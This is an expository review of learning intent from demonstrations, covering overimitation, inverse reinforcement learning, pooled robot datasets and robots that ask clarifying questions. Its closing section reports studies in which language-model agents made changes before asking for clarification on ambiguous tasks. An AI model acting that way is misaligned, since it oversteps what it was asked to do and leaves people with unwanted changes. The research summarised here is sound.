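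Psychologists call this *overimitation*. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) lists later studies that found it in adults and in several cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. Adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012).

People in a laboratory might copy everything because they think the experimenter wants them to. To test this, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A team member posing as a visitor opened it as people approached, without appearing to teach anyone. Most of the children and most of the adults who then tried the box repeated every useless action.

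There are two main kinds of explanation for why learners copy useless steps. They may mistake a useless step for a useful one, which *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) calls "causal confusion", a term robot researchers also use. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) cites an experiment that supports this explanation, in which children copied a useless action less often if the adult performed it with a different tool from the one used to achieve the goal. Alternatively, learners may copy for social reasons, such as fitting in.

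Copying every step can be sensible for a learner who can't tell which steps matter. Suppose an odd step takes two seconds, and leaving out a necessary step wastes a minute. Copying the odd step then saves time on average if there is more than a 1 in 30 chance that it is needed. A learner who has never seen the device may well put the chance higher than that. The argument is weaker for a transparent box, where anyone can see that a step does nothing.

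But a learner who drops every step without a visible effect will sometimes drop part of the intent. The 2021 dual-process paper gives two examples, clinking glasses before drinking and bowing to greet someone. Neither has a mechanical function, yet a learner who left them out would have missed the point. The teacher who always starts wiping at the window end could have a habit, or could be following a rule of the house.

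Children and behavioural cloning both copy useless steps, but children are more selective. They copy more or less depending on who is demonstrating, which tool the person uses and whether the person is addressing them.

### Asking what plan would explain the demonstration

*Rational Inverse Reasoning*, the paper whose questionnaire opened with the red circle and blue box, tries to give robots some of this ability. It represents an intent as a short program that takes the objects in a scene and returns goals, their order and any constraints. A robot can run a program for "put the utensils in the pot, in size order" in a kitchen with different utensils, using a planner to work out new movements.

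An image-and-text model proposes candidate programs from one to three demonstrations. For each candidate, the planner generates other ways someone with that goal could have acted, and the system scores how reasonable the demonstration looks compared with them. A detour counts as evidence for an intermediate goal only if a more direct route was available. The model then uses the scores to propose better candidates.

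The scoring also favours specific explanations. Suppose a person puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. If only the final position mattered, few of the planner's efficient movements would keep the mug upright by chance, so "keep it upright" gains support. This usually matches common sense, but it has the same weakness as strong sampling. A teacher's habits are also unlikely to arise by chance in the planner's movements, so a habit such as starting at the window end could look like a requirement.

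The paper reports tests on 35 tasks in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The table shows how often the inferred program produced the right behaviour in new scenes, compared with using the image-and-text model without the planner's scores.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mainly spatial tasks | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| 25 mainly spatial tasks | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
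| 10 tasks with conditions, counting or ordering | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

With a physical arm, the system found the right intent for three of four tasks after one demonstration. Two more demonstrations didn't increase that number, but they raised success in new scenes from 42% to 57%. Without the planner's scores, success after three demonstrations was 10%.

To compare the system with people, the researchers asked 24 participants to watch a clip of each simulated task and write down what they thought the task was. Participants then watched two more clips of the same task and revised their explanations. The researchers excluded one person who had misunderstood the survey. A language model then compared the remaining answers with the true programs, and people checked its results.

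People were far from perfect, despite a lifetime of experience with other people's intentions. They did better than the system when both saw the same number of demonstrations and gave one answer each, but with three demonstrations the system beat people who had seen only one. The system also matched people when it was allowed five guesses and beat them with ten, though people had only one guess. Some human errors may have been errors in wording, since participants had to state conditions and orderings precisely.

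The system interprets demonstrations literally, assuming that the demonstrator is pursuing the goal fairly efficiently. It gives no weight to a goal that the person never achieved in the demonstration, so it couldn't learn from a failed attempt as observers could learn from a risky jump. If a person makes a detour for emphasis, the system might also infer an extra subgoal.

### From small tasks to robot operators and annotators

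The grid experiments show that telling people about a learner can change what they demonstrate, even without training them to teach. A company could give robot operators or people who write example answers a similar instruction at little cost. But the participants had advantages that such workers usually lack. They knew that only colour was in question, had just practised as learners on all eight possibilities, and earned money when their partner did well. Teachers attend to some features and neglect others, and an operator who has never thought about the colour of the cloth has no reason to vary it.

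Operators may also have less freedom to add movements just to teach the learner. Steering a robot arm by remote control takes effort, and someone paid by the recording loses money by making detours. In the tile task, detours carried no penalty. People did accept penalties to show what jumper tiles could do, but these were small, and a partner's correct answer was worth 50 points. None of these experiments measures how operators or annotators behave in ordinary work, when they may not know what the learner will do with their demonstrations.

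The benefit of showing also depends on the learner. People who were showing returned to tiles they had already crossed, which helped an algorithm infer which colours were safe. A cloned policy would learn to return to tiles as part of the task. An instruction to "show the robot what matters" could therefore make the data better for inverse reinforcement learning and worse for behavioural cloning, unless the operator knows which method the engineer will use.

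## Demonstrations from several people and settings

Operators in different kitchens may accidentally vary details that a single operator would never think to vary, such as the colour of the cloth. Suppose five people each show a robot how to wipe a table, and each independently has a one-in-two chance of starting at the window end. The probability that all five start there is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. If at least one starts somewhere else, a learner that keeps only what the demonstrations have in common won't treat starting at the window end as part of the task.

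People have many habits, so all the demonstrators can share a few by chance. With 100 habits like this one, five people would share about three on average, and ten people would share about 0.1. A habit that nine people in ten have is harder to remove. The chance that five people all have it is 59%, and it takes 29 people to bring that chance below 5%.

This arithmetic holds only if the habits are independent. If everyone starts at the window end because the sink is there, or because the training script shows it in a photo, the five-hundredth person adds no more information than the second. If a shared cause produces the habit with probability c, and people otherwise pick it up independently with probability q, then n people all show it with probability c + (1 − c)qⁿ. With c = 0.2 and q = 1/2, the probability is 22.5% for five people and never falls below 20%, however many people the engineer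 hires. To remove a shared habit, the engineer has to change its cause by moving the camera, rewriting the script or recording in another building.

### What a second setting rules out

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a maze of squares to illustrate why it helps to observe an agent in a new setting. From every starting point, the agent takes the shortest path to square x and stays there. It could behave this way whether only x is rewarding or another square, y, is also rewarding but less so than x.

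The experimenter then moves the walls. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to y, which is four steps away, rather than x, which is eleven. An agent that valued only x would have walked the eleven steps, so this choice rules out that reward, even though it fitted the first maze perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.8, and ignoring anything the agent collects on the way, the choice also implies that y is worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as x. If the agent still chose x when x was ten steps away and y was four, y would be worth at most 26% as much. Watching the teacher again after the rewiring at A would likewise have exposed the shaped reward in the earlier example.

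Amin and Singh also ask how many environments an experimenter would need if they could design them freely. They assume that rewards depend only on the state, and they ignore differences of scale or an added constant, which never affect behaviour. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent in each one either stay or move to its partner. The choices reveal the better state in each pair, so every round halves the list of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of all the gambles at once, and each round halves the range in which each state's value could lie.

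The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the maximum error. For 100 states and a maximum error of 1%, about 21 environments are enough.

Experimenters can't change a real kitchen so freely. When they have only a limited set of environments to choose from, Amin and Singh propose picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining rewards. They prove that this greedy rule needs only slightly more environments than the best possible plan. They tested it on 10 × 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many attempts to infer these values from a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) add in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity persists in a single environment even if the human acts alongside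 the machine and tries to resolve its uncertainty.

Engineers usually have to work with whatever settings their demonstrators happened to be in. For that case, Rolland and colleagues give an exact test. Their experts are noisy in the way that Cao and colleagues assumed, so one expert leaves one free number, v(s), for each state. Two experts with the same reward but different transition tables, T¹ and T², or different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, provide two formulas for that reward, and the formulas must agree for every state and action. With n states, this gives a system of equations in 2n unknowns. One degree of freedom, the added constant, always survives. The learner can recover the reward up to that constant if and only if the equations settle everything else:

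rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ | I − γ₂T²ₐ ] = 2n − 1

Here Tₐ is the transition table for action a, and the matrix stacks one such pair of blocks for every action. Its *rank* is the number of independent equations. The two settings must differ enough that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that could go undetected as shaping in both.

This condition is often easy to satisfy. In 100 tests on random worlds with 18 states and five actions, the rank reached the required 35 every time. On a 10 × 10 grid, the experts only had to differ in their discount factors or in how often they were knocked off course. But small errors in the transition tables can change the rank, and engineers normally have to estimate those tables, so Rolland and colleagues also provide a version of the test with a safety margin.

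A robot rarely needs to know the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from two settings will produce the best behaviour in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would add no further information. In their example of a grid with wind, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward fully, but four experts who had faced different winds were enough to find the best policy for any other mix of winds.

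### Pooled robot data

Robot researchers already pool demonstrations from many settings. Open X-Embodiment, a collection from many laboratories, holds more than a million recordings. Yet when Xing and colleagues asked models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, the models reached for a can of Coke. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the collection's structure. Each laboratory recorded its own tasks in its own rooms, and most of the separate sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 overlap between sub-datasets. A model can therefore identify the laboratory from the background and use that to predict the task.

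Xing and colleagues measure how strongly such a collection links the features that matter for the task, u, to those that don't, v. In a simplified case, two equally large sub-datasets have no values of u or v in common, and u and v are unrelated within each one. Seeing v then reveals the sub-dataset, which is worth one bit of information about u. Dividing that bit by the average uncertainty about u and v gives

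2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the internal variety, in bits, of u and v in both sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset shows one task from one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1, its maximum. If each factor takes four equally likely values in each sub-dataset, it has two bits of variety, so C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3.

The one bit remains however large C becomes. More variety inside each sub-dataset makes the link a smaller share of what there is to learn, but any viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty. Breaking the link requires overlap between the sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit for the measure that reaches zero when the sub-datasets share all their values, but this limit is reliable only if the shared values are equally common in both. For example, two kitchens might both have yellow and blue cloths and both record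 the same two tasks. If yellow cloths and the first task each make up 99% of the recordings in one kitchen and 1% in the other, the measure is still about 0.86.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues varied these properties one at a time by widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, moving the two ranges closer together, or adding object positions. In nearly every case, policies that had relied completely on the viewpoint began to complete some of the crossed trials. They stopped following the viewpoint before they became competent at the task. The exception was a policy that received no instructions, which did not improve with more object positions.

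More variety can also hurt performance. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, the crossed success of one model, MiniVLA, fell to zero. The new viewpoints split two sub-datasets into ten, and each viewpoint now identified a single task.

The same thing can happen by accident. In one laboratory's recordings, people moved things around in the background while the robot worked through its list of tasks, so the background indicated which task the robot was doing. In another laboratory's, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it did not cause this problem.

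Their test on a physical arm suggests a remedy that takes less work than filming every task from every viewpoint. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 recordings of the arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed from the left, and 20 of it doing the same with a snack bag, filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table throughout. They then swapped the viewpoints and scored each trial from video, giving 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for none.

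| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one viewpoint each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus computer-generated views from the other side | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object acted as a bridge between the two sub-datasets, but nobody filmed either of the original tasks from the other side, so the rule "on the left, take the tissue bag; on the right, take the snack bag" still fit every recording of those tasks. In terms of the inequality from Xu and colleagues, the policy could gain nothing from the instruction when each viewpoint came with one task, but it can gain something once each viewpoint comes with two. The bridging data seem to have shifted the model toward a different rule among those that still fit, so another model might respond differently. The test was also small, with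 ten trials per condition, and it had no comparison in which the researchers added the same number of recordings without a bridge.

The engineer still has to know which factors to bridge. Gerigk and colleagues point out that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation. Xing and colleagues advise holding a factor constant if it is hard to vary independently. If the camera never moves, for example, the policy can't use its position to identify the task, although the policy may fail if somebody later moves the camera.

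### Operators with different styles

The 1/32 calculation leaves out a drawback of pooling demonstrations from several people. Differences between the demonstrations help a learner that looks for what they have in common, but a cloned policy has to reproduce those differences.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, published recordings that later researchers have used to study this. For each simulated task, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. In a second set, six operators gave 50 each, of whom two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. These are the success rates on a task that involved placing a square nut on a rod, for cloned policies with and without a memory of earlier observations:

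| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| The experienced pair | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The inexperienced pair | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Policies trained on demonstrations from six people performed worse than those trained on one person's, even though the six gave 50% more demonstrations. Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's improved the policy with memory but worsened the one without. Because the six also differed in skill, we can't tell from the table whether their policies were worse because more people gave demonstrations or because some of those people were less skilled.

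Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, reanalyzed these recordings and found that much of the difference in skill on the nut task was a difference in pace. The inexperienced pair took almost twice as long per demonstration, and policies trained on their demonstrations copied this slowness, which presumably nobody intended to teach. Under the usual limit of 25 seconds, an engineer needs 1.55 times as many of their demonstrations to match the experienced pair, but only 1.11 times as many with a limit of 100 seconds. On a second task, moving a can between bins, most of the gap remained at the longer limit.

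Guo and colleagues then measured how much less useful demonstrations became when mixed. Matching 100 demonstrations from the experienced pair took about 138 split evenly between the two pairs, rather than the 122 expected if each demonstration kept the value it had within its own group. With 100 demonstrations and the longer limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on the inexperienced pair alone. Even pooling the two experienced operators lowered success in a test with 40 demonstrations. Still, adding the inexperienced pair's recordings to an equal number from the experienced pair raised success at all four sizes tested, so they are worth using if an engineer already has them.

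Differences in pace can confuse a learner. Many policies take an image and predict the movement over the next moment. If two operators follow the same path at different speeds, the same image is paired with a short movement from one and a long movement from the other. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, trained a network to predict the typical speed for each image, then stretched or compressed the recorded movements to match. Doing this throughout training raised a robot's average score on four household tasks from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as from 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

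Shi and colleagues could not make every movement equally fast, because inserting a plug requires slow alignment and pouring requires pauses. Their method also does not suit table tennis, where speed is part of the skill. So they treat an operator's pace as incidental and the path as a meaningful choice. This assumption is sensible for wiping a table, but it comes from the designers, and the recordings would look the same if some operators had slowed down on purpose.

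Variation in the paths a robot is shown can also cause problems. For *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated demonstrations in which a simulated arm approached its target from more or less varied directions. Some variety made policies more robust, because they had seen more of the surrounding space. Too much reduced success, which Luo and colleagues think happened because the policies chose the wrong approach or combined two incompatible ones. With more data, the best level of variety was lower, and any added variety worsened the performance of π0.5, which had already trained on many robot recordings. When three people collected data with a physical arm, moderate variety was best for stacking cubes, while uniform demonstrations were best for opening a drawer and putting a toy in a basket.

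Demonstrations that take different paths need not conflict if the learner can tell the paths apart. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) reports a simple simulated task in which scripted operators moved an object past a wall. Including operators who went around opposite sides did not lower success, because the robot's position showed which route it was on. But with 270 demonstrations, using six operators of mixed skill instead of one lowered success by 38 to 49 percentage points.

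Mandlekar, Guo and Luo and their co-authors all tested policies in situations much like the demonstrated ones, where a policy that has learned an incidental feature does as well as one that hasn't. Their results therefore may not justify hiring one skilled person and asking for uniformity. When Shi and colleagues included unfamiliar objects and visual distractions in their tests, variety of tasks and scenes helped. Of three pretraining sets of equal size, the one with few scenes led to an average score of 0.33, the one with the most relevant tasks 0.36, and the one that sampled every task 0.46. So it may be better to vary the settings than the operators, unless the incidental feature is an operator's habit.

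Software that selects good demonstrations can remove the variety gained by recording several people and settings. Guo and colleagues list several such methods, including one that favours demonstrations whose actions are predictable from the situation and one that filters out those incompatible with an existing policy. If four of five people start wiping at the window end, a filter for consistency may discard the fifth person's recordings, which are the only evidence that the window doesn't matter. A method that scores demonstrations by their effect on success has the same weakness if the robot is tested in the room where everyone recorded.

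Researchers have little evidence on how much the number of demonstrators matters in itself. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which describes a collection of first-person videos of skilled work, notes that no controlled study of pretraining on such videos has varied the number of demonstrators while keeping the hours of video fixed.

### When demonstrators want different things

So far the demonstrators have differed only in habits, skill and surroundings, but they may also want different things. Rolland and colleagues' theorems explicitly assume that they all want the same thing. In the green-ball room, suppose that one teacher wants any ball and grips a red ball, while another wants any green object and grips a green cube. Of the twelve intents on the restricted list, only "any object" fits both demonstrations, so elimination leaves an intent that neither teacher has. It would have been the right answer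 if one person had given both demonstrations.

Averaging the behaviour doesn't help either. If one person in a household keeps mugs on the top shelf and another keeps them on the bottom shelf, the average of their movements ends in the gap between the shelves. A policy that picks one of the two shelves at random avoids the gap but will regularly go against someone's preference.

Inverse reinforcement learning can sometimes reveal that two experts have different rewards, because their equations will then usually have no common solution. A learner that checks for one could report the conflict. But errors in the estimated policies also leave the equations without an exact solution, so a learner built for real data has to accept an approximate fit. It may then return a compromise reward without indicating that the experts disagreed.

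The engineer could instead record who gave each demonstration and infer a separate goal for each person. But the learner would then have fewer settings from which to infer each goal, so some of the ambiguity that pooling removed would return. It would also have to decide whose goal to follow. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which demonstrators differ in skill. Its method doesn't assume that most demonstrations are good, but it must query an expert once to resolve an ambiguity that remains in the recordings. When people disagree about the goal, there may be no expert to ask, because the top shelf is the right place in only some homes.

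A company that collects demonstrations can avoid much of this disagreement by giving all its operators the same written goal. But if the instructions also prescribe the movements, they become a shared cause of how the operators move, and adding more operators can't cancel out its effect. Instructions that state the result and leave the method open keep the operators' habits independent, but they also produce the mixed styles that made Guo and colleagues' policies harder to train.

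## Tests of learners that ask the teacher questions

More demonstrators can supply variety that a single teacher would never think of, but each demonstration still shows only something the teacher wants. A learner that asks questions can also find out what the teacher doesn't want, because the teacher can answer "no". In the green-ball room, a demonstration with one green ball was consistent with four possible intents, and demonstrations with more balls could never rule out "any object". Two yes-or-no questions are enough to tell all four apart.

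| Intent | "Would a red ball do?" | "Would a green cube do?" |
|---|---|---|
| Green ball | No | No |
| Any ball | Yes | No |
| Any green object | No | Yes |
| Any object | Yes | Yes |

With the restricted list of intents, the learner needs one question per attribute. If there are 20 attributes, one demonstration leaves about a million possible intents, and 20 questions would be enough to choose among them. Without the restriction, the learner would have to ask about every kind of object it hasn't seen, which takes five questions with two attributes and 143 in Bensch and Hellström's version with four. Questions can replace many demonstrations, but the designer still has to restrict the possible intents.

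### Three kinds of query

Robot researchers were already planning dialogues about the user's intentions in the 1990s. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied robots' questions from the teacher's side and distinguished three types. In a *label query*, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a *demonstration query*, the robot sets up a situation and asks the teacher to show what to do there. In a *feature query*, the robot asks about some aspect of the task, as in "does the colour matter?"

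Cakmak and Thomaz studied what people ask when they are the learners. They showed 12 participants two videos of each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as putting all the blue objects in a bin. Participants could ask questions before, during and after their own attempts, and they asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most were yes-or-no questions. Participants used an action or gesture with 59% of their feature queries, such as holding up a green circle while asking whether the top layer had to be green. A robot can do the same to ask about a tilt or a grip that is hard to put into words.

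In a second experiment, 18 people taught three pouring skills to Simon, a robot with a humanoid upper body. After two demonstrations of each skill, Simon asked two questions that the researchers had prepared.

| Query type | Time to ask | Time to answer | Voted smartest | Voted easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
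| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The differences in ease could be due to chance, but the preference for feature queries as the smartest was statistically significant. Some participants didn't understand a feature query until the experimenter repeated it, and without those cases the average answer took 4.1 seconds. The experiment can't show which type of query teaches a robot the most, because Simon didn't learn from the answers. Each type was also used with a different skill, so the skills may explain some of the differences.

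A negative answer to a label query applies to the whole movement, so it doesn't show the robot which part to change. The robot may also spill the cereal while performing the movement it is asking about. But label queries can reveal acceptable behaviour that teachers don't demonstrate. One of Simon's label queries showed a valid way of pouring cereal that no participant demonstrated, probably because the arm was hard to guide into that position.

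### Choosing the most informative question

A learner with several possible questions can choose the one that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. This reduction is the *expected information gain*:

IG(q) = H(I) − Σ P(a|q) H(I|a, q)

Here I is the teacher's intent, H is uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the possible answers a to the question q. After one green ball, the learner that assumed random picks gave "green ball" a probability of 1/2, "any green object" 1/4, "any ball" 1/6 and "any object" 1/12, for a total uncertainty of 1.73 bits. If it asks about a green cube, either answer leaves two intents with odds of 3 to 1, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the question removes 0.92 bits. Asking about a red ball removes 0.81 bits on average. Asking about a red cube removes only 0.41 on average, because the answer is very likely to be no. The learner therefore asks about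 the green cube first and the red ball second, and the two answers remove all the uncertainty.

This calculation assumes that the teacher always answers correctly. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rewrite the same quantity in a form that shows what happens otherwise:

IG(q) = H(a|q) − E[H(a|I, q)]

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the teacher's answer, and the second is the teacher's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible intents. If the teacher answers the question about the green cube wrong one time in ten, the question's value falls from 0.92 bits to 0.48, and the learner should ask about the red ball first instead.

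Bıyık and colleagues compare information gain with *volume removal*, a popular alternative that aims to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. A robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, might ask a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would eliminate half the range, but few people could tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives its highest score to a question whose options are identical. In their experiments, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a physical robot. In all three settings, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier.

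They also give a rule for when to stop asking. The designer assigns each question a penalty, and the learner stops once every remaining question's penalty exceeds the information it would provide. This is optimal for a learner that maximises information minus penalties, but the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the teacher's time is worth. Information gain also counts every bit about the intent equally, so a bit about how to handle cubes counts as much as any other, even if the robot will never encounter a cube.

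*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) adds a measure of which object attributes people find easy to remember. The rankings came from 1,200 people, who mostly put text and colour near the top and material and size near the bottom. The system asks about the attribute with the highest information gain and uses the rankings to break ties. In a test with photographed scenes and crowdsourced answers, it identified the right object after one question 88.5% of the time. An image-and-text model that wrote its own questions achieved 79.4%, or 73.7% when it had to pick a single attribute to ask about. The test used only scenes that one well-chosen question could resolve and assumed that the robot had detected every object correctly, so the success rate in a real kitchen would probably be lower.

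### Settling a reference frame by asking

Asking the technician is a good way to find out whether a stored position is relative to the robot's base or to a nearby object, because the technician usually knows. *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, by Franzese, Celemin and Kober, describes a system called LIRA that starts from one demonstration, such as an arm reaching for a cup on a coaster. When the scene changes, LIRA computes where each candidate reference frame would send the arm and groups the frames that agree. If there is only one group, LIRA moves the arm without asking. Otherwise, it moves the arm toward the largest group's goal and asks for feedback. Depending on the version, the person says whether the goal is right, pushes the arm in the right direction, or moves it to the right place.

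In the tray example, all three programs agree while the tray stays put, so the robot has nothing to ask. Once somebody slides the tray, the arm heads for the point that two of the three programs give, and the technician's approval eliminates the program that ignores the tray. The other two still agree, so the robot doesn't ask about rotation until somebody turns the tray. This avoids questions whose answers wouldn't change what the robot does, but somebody has to be there to answer when the programs disagree.

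Twelve engineering students used LIRA to teach a robot arm to stack three pairs of boxes. They also taught a second system, which chose at random when frames fitted equally well and needed a complete new demonstration after a mistake. LIRA at least halved the teaching time, because a correction took about one second of contact and a new demonstration took about two minutes. LIRA never stacked the boxes wrongly, and participants reported a lower workload with it. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and a rule such as picking the nearest object might have needed fewer new demonstrations.

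LIRA treats a lack of correction within a time limit as approval, so a teacher who looks away can confirm a wrong guess. It also can choose only from the frames on its list. Franzese and colleagues give the example of a cup that belongs midway between a spoon and a cereal box, a position that neither object's frame can express. They solve this by adding every pair of frames as a candidate, but with four frames this adds six candidates and potentially more questions.

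### Inattention or indifference

A robot could also use the variation between demonstrations to decide what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at different distances in different demonstrations. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but be too busy with the rest of the task to show it.

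Their model gives each feature φᵢ, such as distance from the laptop, a reward weight θᵢ and a level of attention βᵢ. The probability that the teacher demonstrates a path τ is then

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Attention and weight affect the demonstrations only through their product, which is zero if the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or cares but pays it no attention. Both teachers produce the same range of paths, so even unlimited demonstrations can't distinguish them. Similarly, a weight of 2 with half attention produces the same range of paths as a weight of 1 with full attention. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating a teacher's goals from the teacher's errors.

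The robot tries to find neglected features and ask about them:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as distance from a fork.
2. The robot measures how much each remaining feature varied across the demonstrations. A teacher who attends to a feature tends to keep it within a narrow range.
3. It compares these variances with those of simulated teachers who did or did not pursue each feature, because a normal spread for one feature may be a wide one for another.
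4. It calculates a probability for every possible set of neglected features and selects the most probable set. Four features make 16 sets, and eight would make 256.
5. It tells the teacher which features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
6. It infers one set of reward weights from all the demonstrations, but assumes low attention to the named features in the old ones and high attention in the new ones. For the other features, it assumes the reverse.

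The separate weighting matters because someone concentrating on the laptop may be less careful to keep the cup upright. If the learner weighted all demonstrations equally, it might infer that spilling coffee is acceptable. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this approach generally recovered the reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand, keeping the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature that the initial demonstrations had neglected. The researchers added each participant's demonstrations to the initial ones, retrained the robot, and measured the change in the true reward of the paths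 it rated highest. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths, the average change was +0.021 when the robot named the feature, −0.018 when it gave no guidance, and −0.016 when it showed its path.

The improvement is only about 2% of the range, and it depends on the separate weighting. In the main comparison, the researchers applied that weighting only when the robot had named a feature, because only then did the learner have information about what the participant was supposed to focus on. With ordinary weighting, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. With separate weighting in all three, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit seems to have come from how the learner interpreted the demonstrations, so the study doesn't establish that people gave better demonstrations after hearing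 the feature's name.

Naming a feature changed what people demonstrated. When the robot asked about distance from a person, participants differed much more in how close they came to the laptop, presumably because they were paying less attention to it. They also interpreted the request differently. When the robot was uncertain about distance from the laptop, some participants showed a safe working distance, bringing the arm closer to the laptop than before, while others kept it as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name. Workload scores didn't differ significantly between methods, although they had expected naming the feature to reduce workload. They had also expected it to be the most popular method, but five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

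The robot always named the correct feature, so this study didn't test whether it can detect neglect in people's demonstrations. The study also didn't test whether the robot can distinguish inattention from indifference, because the researchers had told every participant that all four objectives mattered. A teacher who didn't care about the laptop might still have avoided it because the robot asked for demonstrations that focused on it. Merker and colleagues propose a two-stage version in which the robot first asks whether the feature matters, which Cakmak and Thomaz would call a feature query.

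### Deciding when to ask

Robots and assistants in everyday use also have to decide whether a question is worth asking. Terashima and colleagues describe an earlier system, KnowNo, in which a language model proposes several actions. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then selects a set of actions that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks for help.

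Much of the recent work concerns ambiguous instructions rather than ambiguous demonstrations. In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a robot arm instructions such as "put the fruit on the plate" when the table held several fruits. The robot asked questions until it had a specific instruction, then acted. It succeeded in 82.7% of trials across 11 tasks, with 20 trials each. The comparison model, π0, received the specific instruction from the start and succeeded in 79.1%, so having to ask didn't put the robot at a disadvantage. But the main trials all began with an ambiguous instruction, so they don't show how often the robot would ask unnecessarily.

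Lin and colleagues first trained the robot's language component on 1,150 dialogues, each with one to three rounds of questions. When they then trained that component on movements as well, it completely lost the ability to resolve ambiguity, so they had to leave it unchanged while the rest of the system learned to move. Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations may therefore remove its ability to ask about them.

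Language models that work as agents vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* reports 100 office-work sessions per model, each with information missing from the task.

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
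| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none asked |

Halfway through a task, an agent may already have done work that the answer to its question makes useless, or changed something it shouldn't have. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured only three models, but *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) also found agents making changes before asking for clarification, in 38.8% of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks. An agent that always asked first would avoid this, but would fail to finish tasks that were already clear.

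Training can improve a model's decision about whether to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases. The surrounding software also affects how readily a model asks, according to *AM-Bench* (2026), so a company can't assume that a model will ask as readily in the company's product as it did in a test.

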